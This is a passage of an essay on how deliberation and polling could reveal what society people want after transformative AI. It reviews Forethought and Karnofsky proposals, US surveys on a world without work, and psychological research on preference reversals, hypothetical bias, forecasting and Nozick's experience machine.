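# Asking citizens, through deliberation, what society they would want after the singularity

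## The question, and the steps of a procedure that could answer it

Most public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) deals with its dangers, or with jobs and regulation over the next few years. A smaller literature covers what people would want if the technology worked: who should own the machines, who should make decisions, and what people should do all day. One way to find out is to ask citizens. A poll is the cheapest method, but most respondents will never have had reason to think about the question. Organisers can also bring a group together, give its members information, and let them argue, then bargain over whatever remains unsettled.

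Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A post-singularity society is a society after AI has surpassed humans in nearly all work and technology has changed very fast. Some writers say "post-AGI" instead, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as a human in every area. AI could be transformative without leading to a post-singularity society, just as steam power and factories transformed Britain but left nearly everyone working.

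Suppose a pollster asks a nurse whether anyone should still have to work after the singularity. She ranks a society where everyone receives an income and nobody has to work above one where every adult must work twenty hours a week. Her ranking is a preference, meaning a ranking of options that a person gives or acts on at a certain time. Her reason may be that she has taken orders for thirty years and wants no more of it. The value behind her preference would then be freedom, where a value is a person's standing reason for ranking options as they do. Her neighbour may give the same ranking out of fairness, because he thinks it is wrong to demand labour that nobody needs. A pollster who counts rankings will record their answers as the same, although learning that the income came with close supervision might change her ranking but not his.

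Now suppose the nurse learns who would pay the income and on what terms, and hears from a man whose life fell apart when his factory closed. Her considered judgement is the view she holds after learning the relevant facts and hearing other people's reasons, whether or not her view has changed. Deliberation is the discussion that leads to this judgement, in which people exchange reasons and may change what they want. In negotiation, people with different aims seek terms that each can accept, without having to change those aims. A farmer who believes that labour is part of a good life may never persuade the nurse, but they could still agree that nobody should need a job in order to eat, and that communities may organise themselves around shared work so long as members are free to leave.

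How much each kind of talk is needed depends on where the disagreement comes from. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, grants that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and deliberation can help with that. The essay also grants that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but it takes this as grounds for expecting only very limited convergence on values. That seems right, because health and money serve almost any plan of life. People can agree on them while disagreeing about what a life is for, and that disagreement may matter more once everyone has plenty.

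### Why people want an answer

Part of the reason to ask citizens now is that change could come quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason not to leave everything until then, even though people who live through the change will know far more about it than anyone does now. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that governments or companies could use AGI to make commitments that bind indefinitely, and that whoever controls the most advanced systems might grow into something like a world government. A rule about work or ownership that a few officials settle in a hurry could then outlast them by a very long time.

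*Call for submissions*, a post announcing a survey about the future people want, warns that if the public does not make its preferences known, corporations and wealthy interests will decide instead. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, considers someone tempted to build AGI around their own values. Such a person may lack the power to do it, may object on principle because it would be coercive and undemocratic, or may see that if many people tried, they would race each other to build AGI. Anyone who accepts one of these reasons needs another source of aims, and the natural candidate is what everyone else wants.

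### Two proposals for a shared picture of success

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), lists research that might prepare the world for explosive growth. One project, "Painting a picture of a great outcome", starts from two claims that people seldom hold together. A fast intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would be terrifying, but the technology it produced could also build a fantastic world. Finnveden wants someone to combine a proper fear of handling the explosion badly with a convincing case for "how everyone could get what they want if we just coordinate". Companies and governments would then have a strong reason to coordinate, and less reason to risk everything by racing and grabbing for power. Policy work would add detail, for instance on how to keep cheap weapons out of reach without pervasive surveillance, or what becomes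 of one person, one vote when copying software creates new persons.

MacAskill's arithmetic for the United States shows why Finnveden's case might persuade people. MacAskill would take 80% of a very large pie over an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options average 80% of the pie, but the certain share is better for anyone to whom the first slices matter more than the last, such as people who mainly want comfort, health and time with their families. It may not be better for someone who wants the whole world to live by one faith, because he cares what others do with their slices. So the strength of Finnveden's case depends on what people want, and on how many want things that others' freedom would spoil. Finnveden does not propose asking citizens, and he leaves open who should paint the picture.

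He links to a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) includes the question of what a "realistic best case transition to transformative AI" would look like. Karnofsky thinks the leading AI companies want to do the right thing with transformative AI but have very little to say about what that would be, and assume the worst about what their rivals would do with it. A well-considered vision could win wide endorsement from these companies and perhaps from key people in government. He reckons this would easily be worth billions of dollars.

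His method starts from the generous assumptions that making AI do what its builders intend turns out to be straightforward and cheap, and that the people who can deploy it mostly want what is best for the world. Even then, he finds it daunting to picture the steps to a great outcome. The open questions include who may create digital people, how those people would vote, and whether a global authority would be needed to stop countries from racing to settle the galaxy. He would write down cartoonishly simple stories, such as one in which the United Nations agrees in advance on regulations that its members then carry out, or one in which a benevolent actor imposes a world government by force. Then he would ask what makes most of them sound so bad, fix those faults, and repeat until he had one story that did not seem too absurd to tell someone else.

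Karnofsky requires the result to be "cooperation-compatible", meaning that people can promote the vision openly and that those who expect one another to follow it are reasonably likely to cooperate. A plan to seize the world and then use one's own good judgement fails this condition because nobody else has reason to trust it. He does not expect that people can simply ask the AI what to do, partly because a sense of what success would look like is useful before the AI exists.

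Finnveden proposes imagining an acceptable end point, while Karnofsky proposes imagining how to get to one. In both cases a small number of researchers would do the imagining, and Karnofsky would seek other people's reactions only once he had a draft. Citizens could provide evidence that both proposals lack about which outcomes people would accept and which they would fight.

### Asking about a way station

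A standing objection to asking people for their ideal society is that such ideals age badly. William MacAskill argues in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* that past utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards look dystopian now, and that ours would probably look abhorrent to our descendants. He also objects to fixing the most urgent problems one by one, an approach that Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. During a transition, many huge problems would arrive at once, and a society would have to choose, for example, between speeding AI up to cure disease and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

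MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, a way station: a society that has not reached the best future, and may not yet know what that future is, but is well placed to get close to it. It is like lost travellers who know they should climb to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up. To describe such a society, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's notion of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods would be material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time.

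Applied to work, this means organisers could stop asking whether people should work in the final society and ask what must stay open while people find out. They could also ask whether regions may differ, and who can reopen the matter and when. MacAskill favours reauthorisation clauses, under which a major law or institution lapses unless people renew it, perhaps after twenty years. He points to Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements. Talks on definitive agreements opened after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary start helped to bring in countries other than the United States. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, MacAskill also draws a comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a deliberative process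 that allows experiment and left the outcome open.

People who disagree about which end state they want may well find it easier to agree on conditions, but conditions are not neutral either. In the comments under the essay, one reader proposed markets as a viatopia, with taxes and antitrust law to correct their failures. Another replied that an efficient market outcome can be wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion, so a good result would depend mostly on redistribution. People already disagree about how much to redistribute. Rawls's own list, as MacAskill gives it, includes free choice of occupation, which already weighs against a compulsory working week. Someone who is sure of the right way to live will also see "keeping options open" as a loss. Organisers therefore also need to ask which end states people hope for or dread, if only to learn what the conditions would have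 to protect.

### The steps

A procedure that could answer the question has six steps, though organisers might well go back and repeat some of them.

1. Choose the participants. In one country, a lottery can pick a group that resembles the population. For the world, Finnveden floats a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, sampled from nations in proportion to population, to decide how to navigate the intelligence explosion; that is about one delegate for every eight million people. The people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, and people not yet born cannot attend at all.

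2. Describe the futures. Participants need scenarios, descriptions of possible future societies that they can judge. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, observes that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien, so participants may turn down a society because of the way somebody wrote it up.

3. Deliberate. The nurse, the farmer and the rest question experts and give each other reasons. A confident speaker or a slanted briefing can move the group without improving anyone's judgement.

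4. Negotiate. Where reasons run out, participants look for terms. What each party gets if the talks fail is the disagreement point, and a party that would do well out of failure can extract terms that the others accept only from fear.

5. Combine the answers. Say that 45 participants in 100 most want no duty to work, 35 want a compulsory short week and 20 want voluntary service with extra pay. A vote for first choices picks the abolition of the duty. Finnveden suggests approval voting, in which people tick every option they approve of, and if everyone could live with voluntary service then it wins with 100 ticks. The organisers' choice of rule can thus decide the result.

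6. Interpret the result. It may express lasting values, or a mood that one weekend produced, and some theorists would go further and ask what the participants would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Organisers may report as the will of the people what a few hundred of them said once.

### What people have tried

Searches have found no published exercise that took citizens through all these steps to consider post-singularity societies, though a small or obscure one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from polls on AI futures, some of them from 2026, but these involve no discussion. In mini-publics, organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members learn about an issue, deliberate and report. These groups have dealt with nearer-term or only related questions. Laboratory experiments isolate a single step, such as bargaining, and use tasks much smaller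 than designing a society.

*Preferences for the long-term future*, a research idea that its author abandoned, would have come closer by surveying people about ready-made scenarios, since criticising a future may be easier than inventing one. The samples were to be large, representative and drawn from several countries, because earlier studies had typically used small groups that often differed greatly from the general population. Researchers would also have varied the framing, information and arguments to see how fragile the answers were. But participants would not have discussed the questions with anyone.

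The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which Finnveden cites as previous work, went further in describing possible futures. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, offered up to $100,000 in prizes to teams from anywhere in the world that designed a plausible and aspirational future with strong AI. It reasoned, in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, that people must imagine the futures they could plausibly have before they can know which they would most like. However, the entrants were self-selected, and each team chose what kind of world to design. Their entries could serve as scenarios for a citizens' group, but they don't show how many people would want to live in those worlds.

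## What people say when a poll asks them

Most surveys about AI measure what people fear from it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports one about the futures that AI companies describe as success. The polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans, a sample meant to represent the adult population. Of the respondents, 65% opposed a world without work, 20% favoured it and 15% were unsure. Humans should make all major decisions according to 68%, while 67% took a negative view of an AI-run future and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Legal rights for AI were opposed by 72%.

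Sampling error cannot explain majorities this large. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), which reports an earlier Blue Rose survey on a different subject, gives the usual formula for a 90% interval as p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number asked. With p = 0.65 and n = 2,000, the margin is about 1.8 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because the formula assumes a purely random sample, but it would have to be many times wider to put the majority in doubt. It is harder to work out what people meant by their answers than to rule out sampling error.

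Teslo reads the answers as a rejection of "AI gone right". She points out that much safety research aims to prevent human extinction, but avoiding extinction does not guarantee a world people want. She thinks a world without work, though it sounds wonderful in a story, would strip people of the leverage they get from their labour and their place in institutions. She believes most people sense this, even if they have never heard the researchers' term for it, "gradual disempowerment". If building AI at its present speed brings the changes people dislike, she sees a case for pausing.

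The companies may not want every future in the poll. In a reply that appears in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will to AI systems. Zvi reported in *AI #197* that many people had recently come out against "handoverism", or giving the future over to AI, though he expects strong forces to push that way regardless. So the questions about an AI-run world may describe something that few developers would defend in public. The question about work is a better test of Teslo's claim, since she says the industry presents the end of work as one of AI's main benefits.

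### Who should own the machines

An earlier Blue Rose poll asked 12,000 Americans what terms they would want in a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti published the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, apparently in late 2025. When asked who should own the robots and AI systems, people most often answered that every citizen should own an equal share. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters favored private ownership somewhat more than Democrats did, but they too preferred broad sharing, and age made surprisingly little difference. Landymore (2026), in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*, separately reported majority support for forcing AI companies to move half their stock into a public fund.

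Respondents were much less keen on free time. Younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to welcome pursuing their interests while AI did the work, but fewer than 30% of even those groups thought it a good thing. Most people saw jobs as a source of dignity and purpose. They also preferred a jobs guarantee, under which the government provides work for people who need it, to a universal basic income, which everyone receives whether or not they work. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards the basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the guarantee.

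A jobs guarantee makes less sense in a world where machines do almost all paid work. The government would have to create jobs that hardly any employer needs done, and someone who wants to feel useful may not count those as real jobs. Respondents may instead have been thinking of layoffs in the next few years. Ramamurti also links the guarantee to layoffs, recommending that policymakers work one out in case AI destroys millions of jobs. People can also choose the guarantee for different reasons. The farmer from the earlier example might want it because he believes in labour, and the nurse because she doubts that a basic income would keep arriving once nobody needed her.

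### Dislike, disbelief and distrust

The nurse's doubt also matters for Teslo's argument. Someone who opposes a world without work may dislike that world as described, may doubt the description and judge what she thinks would really happen, or may accept that machines could do the work but distrust the people who would run them. She is rejecting AI gone right only in the first case. Teslo's own explanation rests partly on distrust, because a person who expects to lose her leverage and end up at someone else's mercy is rejecting a future that has gone wrong for her.

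All of these reasons appear when people answer in their own words. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* covers a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Nearly 1,000 of them wrote about what people should do for a living and a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. A man who had spent 40 years in a trade described coming home tired from a productive day and seeing his family succeed as "the greatest reward ever", one that no income from a robot would replace. A woman rejected the premise, writing that "AI will never turn a wrench." The most common theme was that work such as nursing, teaching and therapy needs a human being. Another woman, a Republican, wrote that the savings from AI "cannot be allowed to concentrate in a few hands". The question invited people to name the jobs that would remain, so it probably drew more disbelief than a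 question about a world with no jobs would.

Polls show that many people distrust what leaders say about AI. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 2,716 people. When leaders in government and the technology industry say that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, 56% distrust the statement and 36% trust it. When these leaders say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, 67% distrust them. A world without work is attractive only if the benefits reach everyone, and more than half the public doubts that they will. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

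Trust in AI is also low. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 64% said not much or not at all. This distrust could explain why 68% in Teslo's poll wanted humans to make all major decisions, but so could a belief that people should govern themselves even if AI would do it better. Asking about an AI with a long record of good decisions might separate the two explanations, though some respondents would refuse to believe the record.

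Disbelief in an AI boom seems to explain less. In October 2026 the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults and found that people expect AI to grow the economy but not jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). They seem to accept much of the scenario but to doubt that they would share in the gains. Teslo is probably right that many people would dislike a world without work even on generous terms, given how much they value having a job. But her 65% very likely includes people who would accept such a world on terms they don't expect to get.

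Even if all of it were dislike, that would not show that this future is bad. In Astral Codex Ten's *Real Americans On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that majorities opposed emancipation in 1850 and civil rights in 1950. He concludes that a majority's disapproval is only weak evidence that someone is doing something wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the poll as sufficient reason for a pause. It has less force against using polls to find out what people want, because the majority's opinion is what those polls are meant to measure.

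### The dispute over the pollster

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, accuses Blue Rose of producing Democratic Party messaging. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* covers only the March 2026 report on AI and the cost of living, not the two polls on a world without work. But Blue Rose ran all three, so readers will want to know whether the accusation is true.

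One question in the March report offered a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and encouraging those companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose the workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF objects that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies and leaves out the possibility that new technology raises living standards for both. The final slides measure how much different videos increase support for Democrats. One video's script includes the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF finds no credible basis for that figure.

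ITIF is less convincing when it says that the poll primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy in which technology stacks the deck against them. The stacked-deck line comes from the firm's commentary. The finding that 64% of Americans consider things rigged comes from a separate December 2025 survey that also let respondents choose "mostly fair for everyone."

ITIF also thinks the report should have led with the near-even split between the 44% who are optimistic about the future development of AI and the 41% who are pessimistic. ITIF says the report instead leads with the 69% who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, which it calls a science-fiction hypothetical. But that hypothetical is what anyone studying post-singularity societies needs to ask about. The near-even split is also not very robust, since another question in the same report, about AI's long-term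 impact on society as a whole, found only 18% optimistic, 39% pessimistic and 29% unsure.

None of this discredits the poll Teslo published, and other pollsters have found similar attitudes. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes people as fairly comfortable with AI playing a role as long as it does not make the final decision. But results differ on whether people want to stop AI. In Teslo's poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, which she presents as support for slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who would push the button may only want AI to advance more slowly.

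### How wording moves the answer

An amateur pollster from the San Francisco Bay Area ran into the same problem in 2025, when he paid an online polling service to ask samples of 200 to 500 Americans unusual questions. He first asked whether people would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later. To his surprise, 66% said yes and 14% said no. When he asked whether greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, support fell to 35%, and 35% were against.

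Other proposals got less support when the question was about everyone. A cheap, safe and painless way for people to change their appearance won only 23% support, with 37% opposed. Readers of the results suspected that the wording was responsible. People might want this option for themselves but doubt that the world would be better if everybody had it, for example because others could then copy their appearance. The surveys did not test both wordings on the same technology, so some of the gap may come from differences between living forever and changing one's appearance.

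His questions about plenty come closer to Teslo's subject. He was so surprised by the first result that he tried two more versions.

| What the question described | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A world without work (figures from Teslo) | 20% | 65% |
| Everyone works on whatever they want, for as long as they want, and lives well, while robots do the rest | 51% | 25% |
| Similar freedom, with the goods conjured up by magic and taken from nobody | 38% | 34% |
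| Everyone earns ten times as much, after inflation | 39% | 19% |

Different pollsters asked different people these questions, so small gaps mean little. But the gap between 20% and 51% is far too large for small samples to explain. The two descriptions could easily apply to the same society, but one mentions only what people would lose, while the other mentions what they would be free to do.

The strangest result is that only 39% thought a tenfold pay rise for everyone would be good, though few people would refuse one for themselves. One reader said he would have expected no difference if everybody gained equally, but the question had already allowed for inflation. Others suspected that people reject anything that sounds too good to be true. They suggested asking about something everyone would like but few would believe, such as halving the cost of car insurance. If many people turned that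 down, a pollster would know to treat other refusals partly as disbelief. Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point* uses a similar check for factual answers. Its list of AI services includes an invented one, presumably to catch people who claim to have used it.

In a randomised experiment reported in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 5,556 Americans a description of one technology for improving the body or mind. They randomly varied its purpose (looks, health or productivity), whether it was an implant or a genetic change, whether children would inherit a genetic change, whether it restored or enhanced an ability, and how severe its side effects were. Because chance decided who read which description, a difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the description, whereas a difference between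 surveys may have other causes.

About 53% said they would use the technology. Calling the same improvement an enhancement rather than a restoration cut that share by about five points, as much as severe side effects did. In the health and productivity scenarios, around 28% refused however large the benefit. The enhancement label raised that figure by roughly nine points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5. The people who refused also wrote more often about moral boundaries and human nature. Making the product safer would not have persuaded many of them. This looks like the kind of dislike that Teslo's argument depends on.

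The researchers also asked what the law should be, and only about 6% wanted a ban. Most people who would use the technology still wanted strict regulation, and most who would never use it did not want to forbid others from doing so. Some of the 65% who oppose a world without work may likewise want to keep their own jobs without requiring anyone else to have one. The parallel is imperfect because people who decline an implant can carry on as before, but workers can't keep ordinary jobs that the economy no longer offers.

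The same method would work on whole societies. A pollster could describe a world without work to several random groups, telling one that citizens own the machines in equal shares, another that a few companies own them, and a third that anyone who wants a job can still have one. Teslo's reading would look much stronger if opposition stayed near 65% in every group, but a large drop in opposition under equal ownership would suggest distrust.

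### Asking how to decide

In an older survey, from 2023, three researchers asked 1,000 people in the United States which values they would put into smarter-than-human AI that served as an assistant, a government adviser or a robot. Reflection procedures, or processes for coming up with better values, did well. The researchers concluded that the usual way of choosing an AI system's values would lead to the outcome respondents liked least. Related surveys compared seven ways of settling moral disagreements, including democracy, long thought, and debate between well-intentioned experts.

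The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the survey assumed that such AI existed and public debate has changed a great deal since. The most popular option also seems to have been the one that left most decisions to the AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 68% who, three years later, wanted humans to make all major decisions. Still, the result suggests that people may accept a way of working out what is good even when they can't agree on the answer, much as MacAskill hopes they could agree on a way station.

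A single poll can't show how long an answer will last. In *UK Compass*, a British study from 2026, respondents rated how persuasive policy messages were, moment by moment. Positive visions that named nobody responsible and had no concrete plan did well at first, but their appeal collapsed on reflection. Further thought could therefore make a hopeful future less popular. A poll result may also be a constructed preference, one that people form while they answer. A group that meets for several days can ask who would own the machines, reject a vague reply and propose terms of its own. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask the same questions before and after discussion, so they could see whether the nurse still says no once she has an answer she believes.

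## Why preferences about unfamiliar futures are hard to measure

Someone who says she prefers tea to coffee has drunk many cups of both. If a pollster asks her whether she would want to live for 500 years, she has no comparable experience to draw on, but she will usually give an answer. For half a century, psychologists and economists have studied how people arrive at such answers. They have mostly worked with bets, careers and household bills, so applying their results to a whole society takes some guesswork.

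### Two questions, two rankings

The form of a question can change a constructed preference, as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

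The students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the $16 prize and don't adjust down far enough, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so carelessness about imaginary money can't fully explain them.

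If a pollster asks people how long they would like to live, many will probably start from about 80 years and go up a little. If offered a choice between 80 healthy years and 500, some of the same people might take the 500. Neither answer need be their real preference, because they may not have ranked the options before being asked. Their values can be older and steadier than their rankings, though. Someone may have cared about freedom for decades without ever having compared two life spans.

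### Answers that cost nothing

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Saying yes in an interview is free and pleases the interviewer, and the respondent needn't think about what else the money could buy. In Kalle Seip and Jon Strand's *Willingness to Pay for Environmental Goods in Norway* (1992), interviewers asked 101 Norwegians whether they would pay 200 kroner to join an environmental organisation, and 64 said yes. Those 64 later received a letter inviting them to join and pay, and six of them did so.

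Some of them may have ignored the letter, so the comparison probably exaggerates the bias. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used the same method for real and imaginary payments. The median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, although a few studies found far larger gaps.

Hypothetical bias usually inflates yes answers to questions about a purchase, but it could inflate either answer to questions about a future society. People who say yes to living 500 years do not have to pay for the treatment or postpone having children. The 65% who opposed a world without work in Teslo's poll did not have to turn down an income for life and go back to a job they might dislike.

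### Predicting feelings and tastes

To judge a future, people usually imagine how they would feel in it. *Immune Neglect* (1998), by Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues, reports a test of such predictions. The researchers asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting tenure (a permanent post) or being turned down. The professors expected to be about two and a half points happier, on a seven-point scale, if they got tenure. Among former assistant professors whose decision had come within the past five years, those who got tenure were only about half a point happier than those who didn't. Gilbert and Wilson think people overlook how good they are at explaining disappointments away, and focus so much on one event that they forget the rest of life will go on.

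Someone who pictures 500 years as endless boredom, or endless mourning for friends, may be making this mistake, as may someone who thinks she would be miserable without a job. But people do not adapt to everything, and it would be wrong to tell a citizens' group that they do. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years and found that those who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their earlier satisfaction, even after finding work again. These people were out of work while nearly everyone around them had a job, which may hurt more than having no job in a society where nobody needs one.

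Tastes also change more than people expect. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a set of studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. At every age, people predicted less change in their personality, values and tastes over the next decade than people ten years older reported for the past decade. In one study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see, that week, the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

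Part of this gap could come from people overstating how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers checked this against a survey that had measured the same adults twice, about ten years apart, and the change people remembered was close to the change the survey found. A 500-year life contains nearly fifty decades after childhood, so a person answering the question today is choosing for a future self who may share few of her tastes and perhaps not all of her values.

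### Preferences that fit the circumstances

People sometimes unconsciously adjust their preferences to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster calls these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and his model is the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to compare their lives with others'. A poll taken before the programme might have recorded them as content.

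In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although women's health was hardly better. The survey measured complaints, not preferences, but it suggests how little some people learn to expect.

Nearly everyone has had to accept dying by about 90 and working for most of the years before that. People may therefore believe that a long life would be a curse, or that a job gives life its dignity, because this makes those limits easier to bear. But the beliefs could equally be true. The tradesman who wrote to Change Research about coming home tired from a productive day may have started work because he had no choice, and then found something worthwhile in it. There is reason to test a preference formed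 under a constraint, but it isn't necessarily mistaken.

People can also come to prefer an outcome because they expect it. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay and colleagues gave nearly 300 people different information about who was likely to win (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). The more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the more desirable Democrats and Republicans found it, even when they opposed him. If organisers tell participants that a world without work is inevitable, some will like it better for that reason alone.

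### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), thinks the problem is more basic than wrong predictions. Her example is a person who could become a vampire. To choose rationally, the person must assign a value to life as a vampire, but that value depends on what such a life is like, which nobody can know before living it. Becoming a vampire would also change what the person cares about, so it is unclear whether present or future preferences should count. Paul thinks having a first child raises the same problem. No experiment could remove it, because even people who predict their satisfaction accurately don't know beforehand what the experience is like.

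One reply is to ask people who have already made the change. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this approach on much smaller experiences. In one experiment, 25 students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. They predicted more accurately when they knew only how much another student had enjoyed a date with the same person than when they had seen the person's profile and photograph. But Paul can answer that vampires who praise being vampires are judging by vampire values. And for some changes, such as living for 500 years, there is no one to ask. Retired people and heirs can say something about life without a job, but they live in a society that still depends on other people's work.

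A better reply, at least for political questions, is that people care about many things besides how life feels. The nurse can object to depending on whoever owns the machines without knowing how that dependence would feel. Robert Nozick designed his best-known thought experiment to test whether people care about things beyond their own experience.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They would choose their experiences two years at a time, and nobody would have to stay out to look after others, because others could plug in too. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life. Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought they want to do things as well as feel that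 they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in touch with a reality that humans did not make. If so, hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, is false.

Most people do refuse, but they might be refusing because they would have to leave the life they know. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a cheaper, less reliable one. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% wanted to keep what they had and 5.7% wanted what the other group had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% wanted to keep it and 5.8% wanted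 the reliable one. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) reports that losses tend to weigh about twice as heavily as equal gains, so both groups can see swapping places as a bad trade.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine that a stranger at the door tells them their whole lives so far have taken place in an experience machine, and offers to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions. In the first, students learned nothing about their real lives. In the second, they learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and in the third, that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

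Dan Weijers then tried to remove the influence of familiarity altogether, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), by asking respondents to advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, put the same case to 81 people but made Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, in an experiment summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked online participants about using a machine themselves, telling some that all their family and friends had already accepted their own machines.

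| The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, tested on 79 students | 16% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described | 46% |
| Already in a machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| Already in a machine, real life as a rich artist | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven's machine | 29% |
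| Hindriks and Douven's pill | 53% |
| Personal machine, online participants | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

A rough calculation shows how much of the refusal could come from a preference for staying in one's current situation. It assumes that, wherever they started, some people would choose reality, some would choose the machine, and the rest would stay where they were. If so, the 84% who refuse Nozick's machine include both those who want reality and those who would stay where they were. The 54% who leave De Brigard's machine when they know nothing about the life outside include only those who want reality. People who would stay where they were would therefore make up the remaining 30%.

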